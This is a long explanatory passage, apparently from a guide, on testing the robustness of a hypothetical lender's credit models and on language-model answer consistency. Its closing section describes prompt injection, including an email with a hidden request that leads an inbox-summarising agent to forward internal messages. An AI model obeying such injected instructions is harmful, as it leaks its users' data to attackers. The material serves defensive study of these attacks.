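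Flip rates also miss changes that stop just short of the limit. If a fault raises an applicant's predicted risk from 2% to 7.9%, the decision stays the same, but a slightly worse fault would change it. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that compares a model's confidence before and after a change, without needing the right answers. In the paper's tests on images, the measure detected a shift even when few images were affected. The lender could more simply report the average change in predicted risk alongside the flip rate. Neither figure shows whether the original predictions were correct, so the lender also needs to report accuracy.

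Another test measures how much a model's behavior depends on chance during training. Many training programs use random numbers, for instance to choose which fields each tree in a forest may use, and a number called the seed determines the sequence. The lender can train ten versions that differ only in their seeds. Suppose all ten have an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test cases, but when incomes are missing, two versions change 9% of their decisions and the other eight change 2%. If the lender had run only the ordinary test, it could have released one of the two less stable versions by chance. With both results, it could pick a stable version and confirm the choice on fresh cases, or average the predictions of all ten. The lender's own model is a single decision tree, and training one often involves no random numbers, so the lender should retrain it on random resamples of its loans instead.

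This test gives a misleading result if the team runs two or three seeds and reports the best. It also can't find a mistake that all the models share, such as the false link between version 7 of the application form and high risk. And if the team changes the seed and the test cases together, it can't tell which caused a difference.

When two models perform similarly, the choice of test cases can decide which one scores higher. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) recommends repeating the random split into training and test data as often as the budget allows. For one family of tree-based models, averaging over ten splits improved their ranking about as much as having ten times as much data. A lender that needs a time-based test can't shuffle the loans, but it can repeat the test with several earlier cut-off dates.

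### What the benchmarks show

Researchers long tested how models cope with shifts in data mainly on images and text. TableShift, published in 2023, brought together 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tables with real shifts, for example between regions. Models that did well on ordinary cases also tended to do well after the shift. TabReD, published in 2024, tested models on data from a later period than their training data. Simple neural networks held up fairly well, but models that look up similar past cases did much worse than when the data was shuffled across periods.

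*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) re-examined that result. It kept TabReD's later test data but split the earlier data at random, instead of by date, into a training set and a validation set, which developers use to choose a model's settings. The look-up models improved most, and the ranking moved closer to the usual one. Some of their apparent weakness therefore came from the benchmark's split by date, perhaps because putting the newest cases in the validation set keeps them out of training.

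Much of the recent work concerns pre-trained tabular models, which need no training on the lender's own data. Cheng and colleagues tested an early one, TabPFN v2. They found that it suited small datasets with covariate shift and balanced outcomes but was weak under concept shift, and concluded that tree-based models were still the best general choice in changing conditions.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pre-trained models, including TabPFN v2 and its successors, on three TableShift datasets. Average losses in AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. They were largest when the household poverty level changed and smallest when a model trained on other US regions predicted who would vote in the South. Models that did better on ordinary cases also tended to do better after the shift, as with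 older models.

The third dataset, on home-equity loans, is the most relevant to a lender but the least clear. Loza and colleagues describe its shift as label shift, but a change in the default rate alone wouldn't lower the AUC, so either something else also changed or chance contributed. The ordinary test set had only 278 cases, which gives the AUC a standard error of about 0.03 even if outcomes are evenly split. The paper also classes TabFM as trained on real data but describes TabFM's training data as synthetic, so the paper's comparison of the two kinds of training is hard to trust.

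*Beyond IID*, a much larger study, compared 11 models on 142 datasets with random, time-based or group-based splits. Pre-trained models clearly beat the others on half the datasets and matched the best on another fifth. They fell behind when there were more than 100,000 training records or when the test covered unseen groups. Time-based splits made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for dataset size. On a million loan records from the lender Home Credit, a tuned version of the tree-based XGBoost had an error (one minus the AUC) of 0.128, compared with 0.164 for the pre-trained TabICLv2. Some of the researchers develop pre-trained models themselves, which makes these unfavourable results more credible.

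The strongest results for lending come from a comparison that did not deliberately shift the data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. The pre-trained TabPFN-3 had the best average AUC, 0.764, ahead of 0.750 for CatBoost, another program that combines trees. But TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on every dataset, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, while CatBoost overestimated it by an average of 1.27. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 on average, although averaging partly cancels out errors in opposite directions.

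Baesens and colleagues consider this bias less important when a lender only decides whom to approve. That is true if the lender approves a set share of applicants, such as the safest 60%. The invented lender instead approves everyone whose predicted risk is below a fixed 8%, so it would approve people it should refuse. It could correct the predictions using recent outcomes, but the study split its data at random, so it doesn't show how well such a correction would work in later years.

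### Do methods built for robustness beat ordinary models?

Some training methods optimize a model's performance on the group where it does worst, or under the worst plausible shift, instead of its average performance. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier image benchmark in which carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat many of these methods. The evidence for tabular data is more mixed.

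Kim and colleagues compared several methods with their own, which clusters similar records to estimate groups, then adjusts a very small part of a pre-trained model to improve it on the group where it performs worst. A second version constructs several partial views of the training data and prepares the model for mixtures of them. The table shows some of the accuracy percentages for predicting whether credit-card customers will default and for predicting income in one US state from data on another.

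| Method | Default, average group | Default, worst group | New state, average group | New state, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 64.8 | 30.7 | 78.2 | 64.3 |
| LSR (earlier robust method) | 62.6 | 38.8 | 74.8 | 65.2 |
| GEORGE (earlier robust method) | 62.7 | 56.6 | 73.6 | 62.9 |
| New method, clusters | 69.4 | 60.4 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
| New method, partial views | 69.2 | 57.9 | 79.2 | 71.9 |

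Lowering the threshold for predicting default might achieve much of the large gain on the default data. Kim and colleagues defined each group by a customer attribute together with the outcome, so some groups consist only of defaulters. Only 22% of customers in this dataset default, so a model with the usual 50% risk threshold will miss most defaulters, which probably explains XGBoost's 30.7%. The invented lender already refuses people at 8% risk, so it shouldn't expect a similar gain.

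The tests between states are more informative. Four of the five earlier robust methods in the main comparison did worse than XGBoost on the worst group. The new method did better on average, but in the move from Massachusetts to Michigan, its two versions scored 66.4% and 70.5%, while XGBoost scored 72.0%.

Other positive results have similar limits. In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025), the robust training method ALSO gave the best results on most of 14 tabular datasets, but the comparison used the same neural network throughout, so it doesn't show whether ALSO beats tuned tree-based models. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a model that adds up smooth curves for single fields and pairs of fields. They used a search program to find difficult regions in 40 datasets, removed those regions from the training data, and tested on them. Their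 model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular tree-based program (p = 0.006). The tests covered only unfamiliar inputs and predictions of quantities, not yes-or-no outcomes.

Robust methods don't reliably beat well-tuned ordinary models, although the newest robust methods look promising. The hypothetical lender should start with a well-tuned ordinary model and switch only if another model does better on the lender's own data, both for later periods and for the groups where performance is worst.

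### Changing the words in a text

Tests on tables of numbers are a poor guide to testing business systems that classify text. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a system that detects false reports. Small differences in wording shouldn't change the classification, and the worst mistake is to label a true report as false, because then nobody deals with it properly.

The tester picks equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces a random 5% of the words in each report with words from a broad Spanish vocabulary, and checks whether the classifications stay the same. AESIA calls this a local test because it shows only how the system behaves on inputs close to the chosen reports. A global guarantee would have to cover every possible input in a defined range, and that range is much harder to specify for text than for a loan form.

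The tester needs more than one altered copy of each report. Suppose the tester changes ten words at random in a 200-word report whose classification depends on a single word. One altered copy has only a 5% chance of changing that word, while 60 independently altered copies have about a 95% chance of changing it at least once. The tester should also count changes from true to false separately from changes from false to true. If 10 of 100 true reports switch to false and none of 100 false reports switch to true, the overall error rate is 5%, but the system has failed on 10% of the true reports.

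A more basic problem is that random replacement can delete the word "not", in which case the classification perhaps should change. It also produces sentences that nobody would write. Tamponi and colleagues point out that text can vary at the level of characters, words or sentences, through typos, substitutions or changes of style. Realistic typos and paraphrases that keep the meaning are probably a better test for reports from the public. Random replacement is easy to run, so it is still a useful first check.

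### Why language models give different answers

A large language model may give different answers even when nothing about the case has changed. Suppose a lender uses one to read applicants' letters and decide whether a missed payment has an acceptable explanation. The answer could depend on how the lender words the question or which option it lists first. It could also change when the lender repeats the same question, because these models usually choose their words partly at random.

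*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested how consistently 19 model configurations answered questions about healthcare cases, running each question ten times per configuration. The typical model gave its most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question. The answers were on five- or seven-point scales, where a one-point change may matter little, so a yes-or-no decision would probably vary less.

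A model that gives the same answer every time to one wording of a question can still change its answer when the wording changes. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick 20 genes from the same data. Some models gave almost the same list for two similar wordings, while others gave lists that barely overlapped, even where each wording alone gave very stable results. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compared answers to opposite wordings of the same question. Qwen repeated itself exactly in 80 runs of each request but was still inconsistent between wordings. Llama's mismatch between wordings was 0.184 for single random runs, 0.168 after averaging many runs, and 0.200 when the model always chose its most likely next word, a setting that developers often use to make answers repeatable. Adding a reminder to be consistent made one model more consistent, had no effect on another's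 consistency and made a third less consistent.

The order of the options matters more in some tasks than in others. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had models choose between pairs of names, with each pair shown in both orders. For nearly all prompts, 10–28% of the choices didn't fit any consistent ranking. But *AuAu* (2026), a test of political attitudes, found that reversing the answer options changed average scores by only about 0.03. The two results are compatible because order can matter more when a task has no right answer, and because an average can stay the same while individual answers shift in opposite directions.

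Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, showed that an average can hide large changes in performance on individual questions. They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of questions from four standard tests, and asked each question 20 times with them and 20 times without. For each question, they calculated the change in the share of correct answers. Their instability score is the average size of this change, whether up or down, and a second score is the average drop among the worst-hit 10% of questions.

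GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without extra reasoning. Its overall accuracy moved by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of the four tests, but its instability reached 4.9 points, and accuracy on the worst-hit questions fell by up to 12.2. Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points overall on a graduate-level science test, while accuracy on its worst-hit questions fell by 53.2. Instability tended to grow with the amount of nonsense, and more reasoning reduced it somewhat. A lender can copy the method but can't apply these percentages to its own letters, because the tests used exam questions.

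### Setting a limit on the variation

Some of the variation in such a test comes from the model's ordinary randomness. If a model gets a question right half the time, the share of correct answers in 20 runs before a change and 20 runs after it will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if the change has no effect. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the unchanged runs, measured the apparent instability between them and subtracted the average from their results. The lender can likewise run some unchanged letters several times before attributing differences to the wording.

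A wrong answer harms an applicant whatever caused it, so the limit should cover all the variation together. For each letter, the lender can run the model twice, each time picking the wording and the order of options at random from the versions it might use. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, one of them must be wrong. If they differ on a share d of letters, a single run is therefore wrong on at least d/2 of the letters on average.

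If a wrong answer costs €267, like the average flip in the missing-income example, and an employee can read the letter for €6, the model is worth using only if it is wrong on fewer than 2.25% of letters. A disagreement rate above 4.5% therefore rules it out. The lender might set the limit at 4% to leave some margin. With 2,000 letters, it could accept at most 65 disagreements and be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4%. The lender also needs to test the model on letters for which people have worked out the right answer, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

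If the model fails, the remedy depends on the cause. A majority vote over several runs reduces ordinary randomness. If the model accepts a letter in 80% of independent runs, a vote of five accepts it 94% of the time. Voting does little to reduce the effects of wording or order, which bias every run in the same way. Using one fixed wording and order treats all applicants alike, but it can make the model consistently favour, say, the first option. The lender could instead ask in both orders and send a letter to an employee when the answers differ. If that happens with 3% of letters, the employee's time adds only €0.18 per letter.

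The lender also has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Zhang and colleagues found almost no relation between the questions that made one model unstable and those that made another unstable, with an average correlation of 0.00 on one of the tests. A new version may give unreliable answers to letters that the old one handled well, even if it varies less overall.

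## Resisting people who alter inputs to change a decision

An applicant who falsifies a loan form picks the entry that will get the loan approved, whereas accidental errors happen whether or not they change the decision. Evasion means altering an input at decision time so that a trained model produces the output the attacker wants. Before choosing defences, the lender needs a threat model, which is a description of what such an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have.

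### The lender's threat model

The attacker in this example is an applicant the tree would reject if they gave honest figures. Suppose getting this loan is worth €200 to the applicant, because other lenders charge more. The lender estimates what each false entry would cost the applicant, including time and the risk of getting caught.

| Field | Where the lender gets it | Cost of a false entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
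| Existing debts | The applicant's own statement | €20 |
| Monthly income | The applicant's own statement | €30 |
| Time in current job | A letter from the employer | €300 for a forged letter |
| Missed payments | A credit register | Practically impossible |

An applicant's ability to change the decision also depends on what they know about the model. A first-time applicant may not know that the tree has a cut-off at €12,000 of debt, while a broker with 40 clients can work it out from their results. Many studies assume the worst case, in which the attacker has a full copy of the model.

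The number of attempts a person can make depends on how easily they can pose as several people. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months. He worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A limit on attempts per phone number would have done little to slow him down.

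### Finding the cheapest change that works

Evasion can be written as an optimisation problem:

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ in A(x), subject to f(x′) = approve

Here x is the honest application, x′ is the one the applicant submits, and c is the cost of changing x to x′. A(x) is the set of applications the applicant could submit, and f is the lender's complete system. If the lowest cost is less than the loan is worth to the applicant, the applicant gains by cheating.

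Suppose an applicant has debts of €12,600, a monthly income of €1,900 and 14 months in the current job. For people with less than two years in their job, the tree predicts these risks:

| | Income under €2,000 | Income of €2,000 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Debts over €12,000** | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| **Debts up to €12,000** | 8.4% | 7.5% |

If the applicant fills in the form honestly, the predicted risk is 9% and the lender refuses the loan. Leaving out €600 of debt lowers the prediction to 8.4%, and adding €100 of income instead lowers it to 8.3%, but neither is enough for approval. Doing both costs the applicant €50 and lowers the prediction to 7.5%, so the lender approves the loan. A forged letter claiming two years in the job would also work, with a predicted risk of 7.2%, but it costs €300, so the applicant misstates the debts and income instead. The lender expects to earn €25 on the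 loan, but because the applicant's actual risk is still 9%, it should expect to lose €50.

Scher and Trügler point out that the same mathematics produces counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a person's result. If the lender tells this applicant that they would have been approved with €600 less debt and €100 more income, the applicant learns what to improve but also which figures to falsify.

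### Why business records differ from images

Much of the early research on evasion concerned images, where an attacker can change thousands of pixels slightly without anyone noticing. Pixels are all the same kind of number, so the total size of the change is a reasonable measure of how visible it is. A loan form, however, mixes amounts with categories such as job type, and some fields allow only certain values, such as the loan lengths on offer. Its fields also depend on each other, as when the monthly instalment is calculated from the amount, the interest rate and the length of the loan.

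An attack that ignores these dependencies will often produce an impossible application, which the lender's checks can reject. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared attacks that respected such dependencies with attacks that didn't. Among models with ordinary training, resistance to one kind was unrelated to resistance to the other. A lender that tests with attacks that ignore the dependencies could therefore choose the wrong model.

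*TabAttackBench* (2025) tested five attacks on four models and 11 datasets, and measured how noticeable the changes to the inputs were. But a false entry on a loan form can be far from the truth and still look ordinary. For example, nobody can tell from a stated debt of €5,000 that the applicant owes €15,000.

Another, more fundamental difference is that a false loan application can be identical to an honest one from a safer person, so no model can tell the two apart from the form alone. A slightly altered photograph of a cat, by contrast, still shows a cat, so a better model could recognise it.

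### Verifying fields and limiting attempts

If the lender takes debts from a credit register, the applicant in the example can't falsify them, and falsifying the income alone gives 8.3% and a refusal. The cheapest change that works is then the forged letter, which costs €300, more than the loan is worth. But someone with debts of €11,000 and an income of €1,900 starts at 8.4% and needs only to overstate the income, which costs €30. The lender therefore has to verify income as well, for example through bank records that the applicant agrees to share.

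The lender can limit its checks to applications that it would otherwise approve, because an applicant gains nothing by lying if the lender refuses them anyway. It can also skip those that it would still approve if the debts were somewhat higher and the income somewhat lower. Suppose the lender would approve 30,000 applications a year on the stated figures, and 6,000 of them depend on entries that somebody could plausibly have falsified. At €6 each, checking those 6,000 costs €36,000, compared with €180,000 for all 30,000. If 600 of the 6,000 are false and those applicants have an average risk of 12%, the checks avoid an expected loss of €120,000. A few random checks on the rest would deter people from telling bigger lies.

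Limits on attempts help most against people who don't know the model. If the applicant in the example sends the honest form, then changes the debts, then the income, then both, only the fourth attempt succeeds, so a limit of three would stop them. But extra tries add up quickly, as the earlier calculation with 300 variants showed, and a broker with 40 clients gets 120 tries under the same limit. The lender should also count attempts by broker, device and bank account.

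Attackers can also get round a limit by practising on another model, even one of a different kind. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested this on loan data from LendingClub in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They altered applications to fool a neural network called VIME, then ran them through other models. Before the attack, XGBoost identified 67.9% of the loans that went bad. On the altered applications it identified 10.2%, about the same as under a direct attack (10.3%). A random forest's rate fell from 64.6% to 6.5%, lower than its 27.5% under a direct attack. The models were trained on the same dataset, whereas an outsider would usually have less suitable data.

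### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint guarantees that a more favourable input never worsens the score. If two applications differ only in their debts, the one with less debt must get an equal or lower predicted risk.

The training program enforces this in a tree by rejecting any question about debts that would give the higher-debt side a lower risk. It also has to compare groups further down the tree, because later questions could reverse the order.

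Without a monotonic constraint, a tree can reward applicants for lies that should count against them. In the earlier example of the unrecorded guarantors, the tree learned that very large debts are safe, so an applicant with €20,000 of debt could get approved by claiming €35,000. A monotonic constraint prevents this. It reduces accuracy only where larger debts really do go with lower risk, and recording guarantors in their own field would recover most of the lost accuracy.

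The constraint doesn't stop applicants from understating their debts, the most obvious lie, because it allows lower reported debts to lower the predicted risk. It also doesn't suit every field. A longer loan, for example, could raise or lower the risk, since it reduces the monthly instalment but leaves more time for something to go wrong.

Still, monotonic constraints make a model easier to test. If understating debts and overstating income can never hurt an applicant, the altered application most likely to be approved has the lowest debts and highest income that the test allows. If the lender would refuse that version, it would refuse every milder one, so one test per applicant is enough.

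### Checking a tree exactly

Even without monotonic constraints, the lender can check a single tree completely. Each path through the tree ends in a group defined by ranges, such as debts up to €12,000, income of at least €2,000 and less than two years in the job. The lender lists the groups it approves and compares their ranges with what a refused applicant could claim.

If the applicant in the example could understate debts by up to €1,000 and overstate income by up to 10%, they could claim any debts from €11,600 to €12,600 and any income from €1,900 to €2,090. Both ranges overlap with the 7.5% group's ranges, so the applicant could reverse the refusal. If no approved group overlapped in every field, the lender would have proved that no permitted change could get this applicant approved. Checking a tree with 40 groups takes at most 40 comparisons per applicant, however many amounts the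 form accepts. The lender also has to discard overlaps that break a dependency between fields.

If the lender accounts for the cost of each lie, it can also find the cheapest lie that would get each refused applicant approved. If most of these lies involve income, the lender should verify income first.

Models that combine many trees are harder to check, because an application falls into one group in every tree. With 100 trees of eight groups each, there are up to 8^100 combinations. Most are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, and software can rule out many at once, but it may still fail to finish in time on a large model. The lender's single tree has the advantage of being easier to check, although a model with many trees might predict more accurately.

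### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by training it on altered inputs. Its goal can be written as:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(h(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The model h has adjustable numbers θ, and L measures how wrong its prediction is for an application x with outcome y. The inner maximum finds the permitted change δ that makes the prediction worst. The outer minimum adjusts θ to reduce that worst error, averaged over all applications (E). In practice, the program searches for changes that worsen the current model's predictions, trains the model on the altered applications, and repeats. This search is usually only approximate, so the training doesn't guarantee that the model will resist every permitted change.

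Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks on the LendingClub data, with and without adversarial training. Their attack starts with a fast search that follows the slope of the model's error and penalises broken dependencies. If that fails, a slower search creates many altered applications, keeps the most promising and varies them further. The table shows the percentages they reported as accuracy.

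| Neural network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The percentages seem to cover only loans that went bad. If they measured overall accuracy, TabNet's 0.0% would mean it was wrong about every loan, whereas a model that approved everyone would be right about the 80% who repaid. Adversarial training appeared to make TabTransformer almost immune to manipulation and more accurate on honest applications, but a model can catch more bad loans by refusing more people. These figures therefore don't show how many honest applicants who would have repaid were refused.

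The later study by Djilani and colleagues supports this suspicion. In their tests, an adversarially trained STG scored 81.5% under attack, although an ordinary STG caught only 66.0% of bad loans without any attack. The adversarially trained model probably refuses many more applicants of every kind. Its score is also far above the 12.1% in *TabularBench*, so the result seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

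Djilani and colleagues also tested pre-trained models such as TabPFN v2, which recognised 59.7% of bad loans before the attack and 9.0% under attack. Altering some of the past records supplied with each application, without retraining the model, raised resistance from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, but a lender would still miss most of the bad loans.

Simonetto and colleagues describe adversarial training as the only defence experts consider reliable against evasion. That may be true of defences that modify the model, but a lender can also change what information the model receives.

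In the simplest version of the lender's tree, which asks only about debts, the lender could withstand understatements of up to €1,000 by lowering the cut-off from €12,000 to €11,000. If 1,500 honest applicants a year owe between €11,000 and €12,000 and have a risk of 6.5%, the lender would lose €75 on each one it refuses, or €112,500 in total. Looking them up in a credit register at €6 each would cost €9,000. The lower cut-off also fails against anyone who leaves out more than €1,000 of debt.

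### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can mathematically guarantee that small changes to an application won't reverse a decision, even when the model is too complex to check exactly. The lender makes many copies of the application, adds random noise to the numbers in each, and uses the model's majority answer. A small change to the original application only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't reverse a large majority.

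If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a share p of the votes, the guarantee covers any change shorter than:

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In the worst case, a change of length r moves all the noisy copies straight towards the decision boundary and reduces the majority from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). With noise of σ = 0.5 and a 90% majority, this radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The lender estimates the majority from a sample, so about 920 of 1,000 copies have to agree before it can be 95% confident that the true share is at least 90%.

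A distance of 0.64 has a fairly clear meaning for a photograph, but a lender first has to put the fields of a loan form on a common scale, usually by dividing each by its typical spread. If the typical spread is €1,000 for monthly income and €8,000 for debts, a distance of 0.64 means either €640 of extra monthly income or €5,120 of hidden debt. There is no reason to think these two lies are equally easy to tell. Categories such as job type have no natural distance. Part of the guarantee also covers changes to verified fields, which an applicant couldn't make anyway.

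Smoothing also changes decisions for honest people. Suppose the lender adds noise of 0.5 to debts and income only, a standard deviation of €4,000 for debts and €500 for income. An applicant with less than two years in the job, debts of €11,900 and an income of €2,050 has a predicted risk of 7.5%, and the original tree approves them. But only about 28% of the noisy copies have both low enough debts and high enough income, so the smoothed system refuses them.

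### A rule that anticipates gaming

In strategic classification, a business estimates how people will respond to its rule and chooses the rule accordingly, instead of guarding against every possible change. The business announces the rule first, and people then choose the behaviour that benefits them most after costs. Björkegren and colleagues note that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, although fast methods exist for some kinds of costs.

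The researchers tested the idea with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, much as digital lenders do there. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income or intelligence.

In the first stage, the app offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings per incoming call, to measure how easily people could change each one. The rewards affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

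The researchers modelled the cost of changing a behaviour as quadratic, so each further step costs more than the last. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour and the cost parameter is c, a person shifts that behaviour by β/c. The ordinary rule for predicting income deducted 0.395 US cents for each text sent, and the cost parameter for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts about 11 fewer texts a week. The strategy-robust rule, which the researchers fitted to the behaviour they expected once people gamed the rule, deducted only 0.107 cents, so the model predicts about three fewer texts. This rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

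In the final stage, the app used both kinds of rule and told some participants exactly how the rule worked. The table shows the typical error in payments across all the characteristics the app predicted.

| | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has a reason to game (estimate) | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| People get paid but don't know the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| People get paid and know the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

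When people knew the rule, the strategy-robust version had an error 11% lower than the ordinary version's (p = 0.021). Revealing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%, while the revealed strategy-robust rule had an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret ordinary rule. When nobody had a reason to game the rule, the strategy-robust version's error was about 2% higher than the ordinary version's. For income alone, the difference between the revealed rules was not statistically significant (p = 0.495).

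Secrecy worked fairly well over these short periods. Among participants who didn't know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction. But a patient person can learn about a secret rule, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did, and lenders often have to explain their decisions. Regular retraining doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the researchers' simulations, it performed almost as well as the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than the original rule.

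The experiment is the best evidence that anticipating gaming works with real people, but it differs from lending. The phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Payments rose smoothly with behaviour, whereas a lender's 8% limit gives people just above it a strong reason to cheat and most others none. Loan applicants also usually apply only once, while the participants faced new rules for weeks. This last difference is less of a concern because *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix) reports almost the same cost estimates (a correlation of 0.9987) when using only one randomly chosen week per person and averaging over many such draws.

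### Telling gaming from real improvement

The Kenyan method treats every response to the rule as gaming. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), mentions exams as a different case, since an exam can lead students to learn something useful. It also shows that gaming can improve predictions if the people a business wants to select find gaming easier than others do.

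Verification helps to separate real reductions in risk from manipulated inputs. If the lender uses only stated debts, hiding €600 is easier than repaying it. If the lender checks a credit register, the applicant has to repay the €600 to get under €12,000. But they could borrow the money from a relative for a month, which would leave the register correct and the risk unchanged. Using the average debt over the past six months would make this trick harder.

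The lender can also measure whether such changes reduce risk. It can compare borrowers whose debts fell below €12,000 shortly before they applied with borrowers in the same group whose debts had been below that level for years. If both default at a rate of 7.5%, paying down debt does reduce risk, and the lender can encourage it. If those who recently reduced their debts default at 9%, the tree is classing them as safer because of a change that makes no difference to their risk. The lender would need about 1,400 of these borrowers to measure their default rate to within 1.5 percentage points, so a small lender may have to wait years to have enough of them.

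### Do real attackers optimise?

Few loan applicants probably calculate the best way to alter their inputs. The European bank's loan officers only retyped a few figures, and averaged fewer than two tries per application. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which people under-reported owning flat-screen televisions by 16% after a census had asked about them, apparently to seem poorer. If most manipulation is this simple, verifying income and debts will prevent more of it than adversarial training will.

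Optimisation is still useful as a test, although the objection is right about priorities. In the lender's small tree, the easiest attack it finds is simply to leave out €600 of debt and add €100 of income. An applicant could find this trick by luck or hear about it from a friend, and a broker could then use it for every client. By searching for the easiest attacks first, the lender learns which tricks to expect. It shouldn't treat the results as a forecast, though, because a 90% success rate in a test with full access to the model doesn't mean that 90% of applicants will cheat.

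### Does protection against manipulation also prevent accidents?

A worst-case guarantee also covers accidents, but only those among the changes it allows for. If the lender has proved that no income error of up to 10% can turn a refusal into an approval, a typing error of 5% can't do so either. The proof doesn't cover a yearly income entered in the monthly field, or an error that turns an approval into a refusal.

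For models without such guarantees, *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2020) reports that earlier experiments disagreed about whether resistance to attacks goes together with resistance to distribution shift or conflicts with it. Most of that research used images. There is little direct evidence for loans, because Simonetto and colleagues split the LendingClub data at random and so didn't test their hardened models on a later period.

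*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* compared deliberate changes with random noise of the same maximum size, using records of network traffic. On one dataset, the largest deliberate changes altered 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions, while noise altered 26.1%. On another, the gap between the attack and noise was only 0.6 percentage points for the pre-trained model TabICL. TabICL's weakness on that dataset would therefore matter for accidental errors as well as attacks, whereas much of XGBoost's weakness on the first would appear only under attack. The attack ignored the limits and dependencies of real traffic, so the percentages don't predict how often a real attacker would succeed, but a lender can run the same comparison.

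Tibo and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain why the two kinds of protection differ. Suppose a model has accuracy α, and a change alters the right answer in at most a share ε of cases and the model's answer in a share δ. Accuracy after the change is then at least α − ε − δ. If accuracy starts at 90%, the right answers stay the same and 2% of predictions change, at least 88% of predictions will still be correct. Adversarial training can reduce δ for the changes it covers. In a recession, though, the right answers change, and a model that keeps giving its old answers will be wrong more often.

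The same paper describes a disagreement over whether making a model robust reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. One earlier study found that it does. Another found that it does only when the model has to resist inputs unlike real data. The second result gives lenders limited reassurance, because a believable false application looks just like real data and hides the correct decision. A model that rejects it must also reject honest applicants with the same figures.

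Verification avoids that drawback, but an outage or a batch of duplicated entries at the credit register can affect thousands of decisions at once. The lender therefore has to repeat its tests for missing and wrong data after adding the check.

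## Securing language models that read untrusted documents

When a business uses a language model to read CVs, invoices, reviews or web pages, whoever wrote the document can try to give the model instructions as well as false information. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Unlike poisoned training documents, it leaves the model itself unchanged, so anyone who can send the business a file can try it.

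### Why a document can steer the model

Suppose the invented lender is hiring an analyst and has a language model rank the CVs. The lender's software joins its instructions, the job description and the CVs into one sequence of tokens, and the model produces its answer from the whole sequence. The software can put markers around each CV, and developers train models to ignore commands between such markers, but this learned behaviour sometimes fails. A conventional database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so it never runs the name as a command, whereas a language model has only one channel for both instructions and documents.

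OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's rules, from indirect ones, in which the instructions arrive in somebody else's content. Indirect attacks are the main concern for a business that reads outside documents. They do more harm if the model is an agent, meaning it can also act, for instance by sending emails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden request for a month of internal messages. An agent that summarises the inbox may forward them, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

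### Lies and persuasion are a different problem

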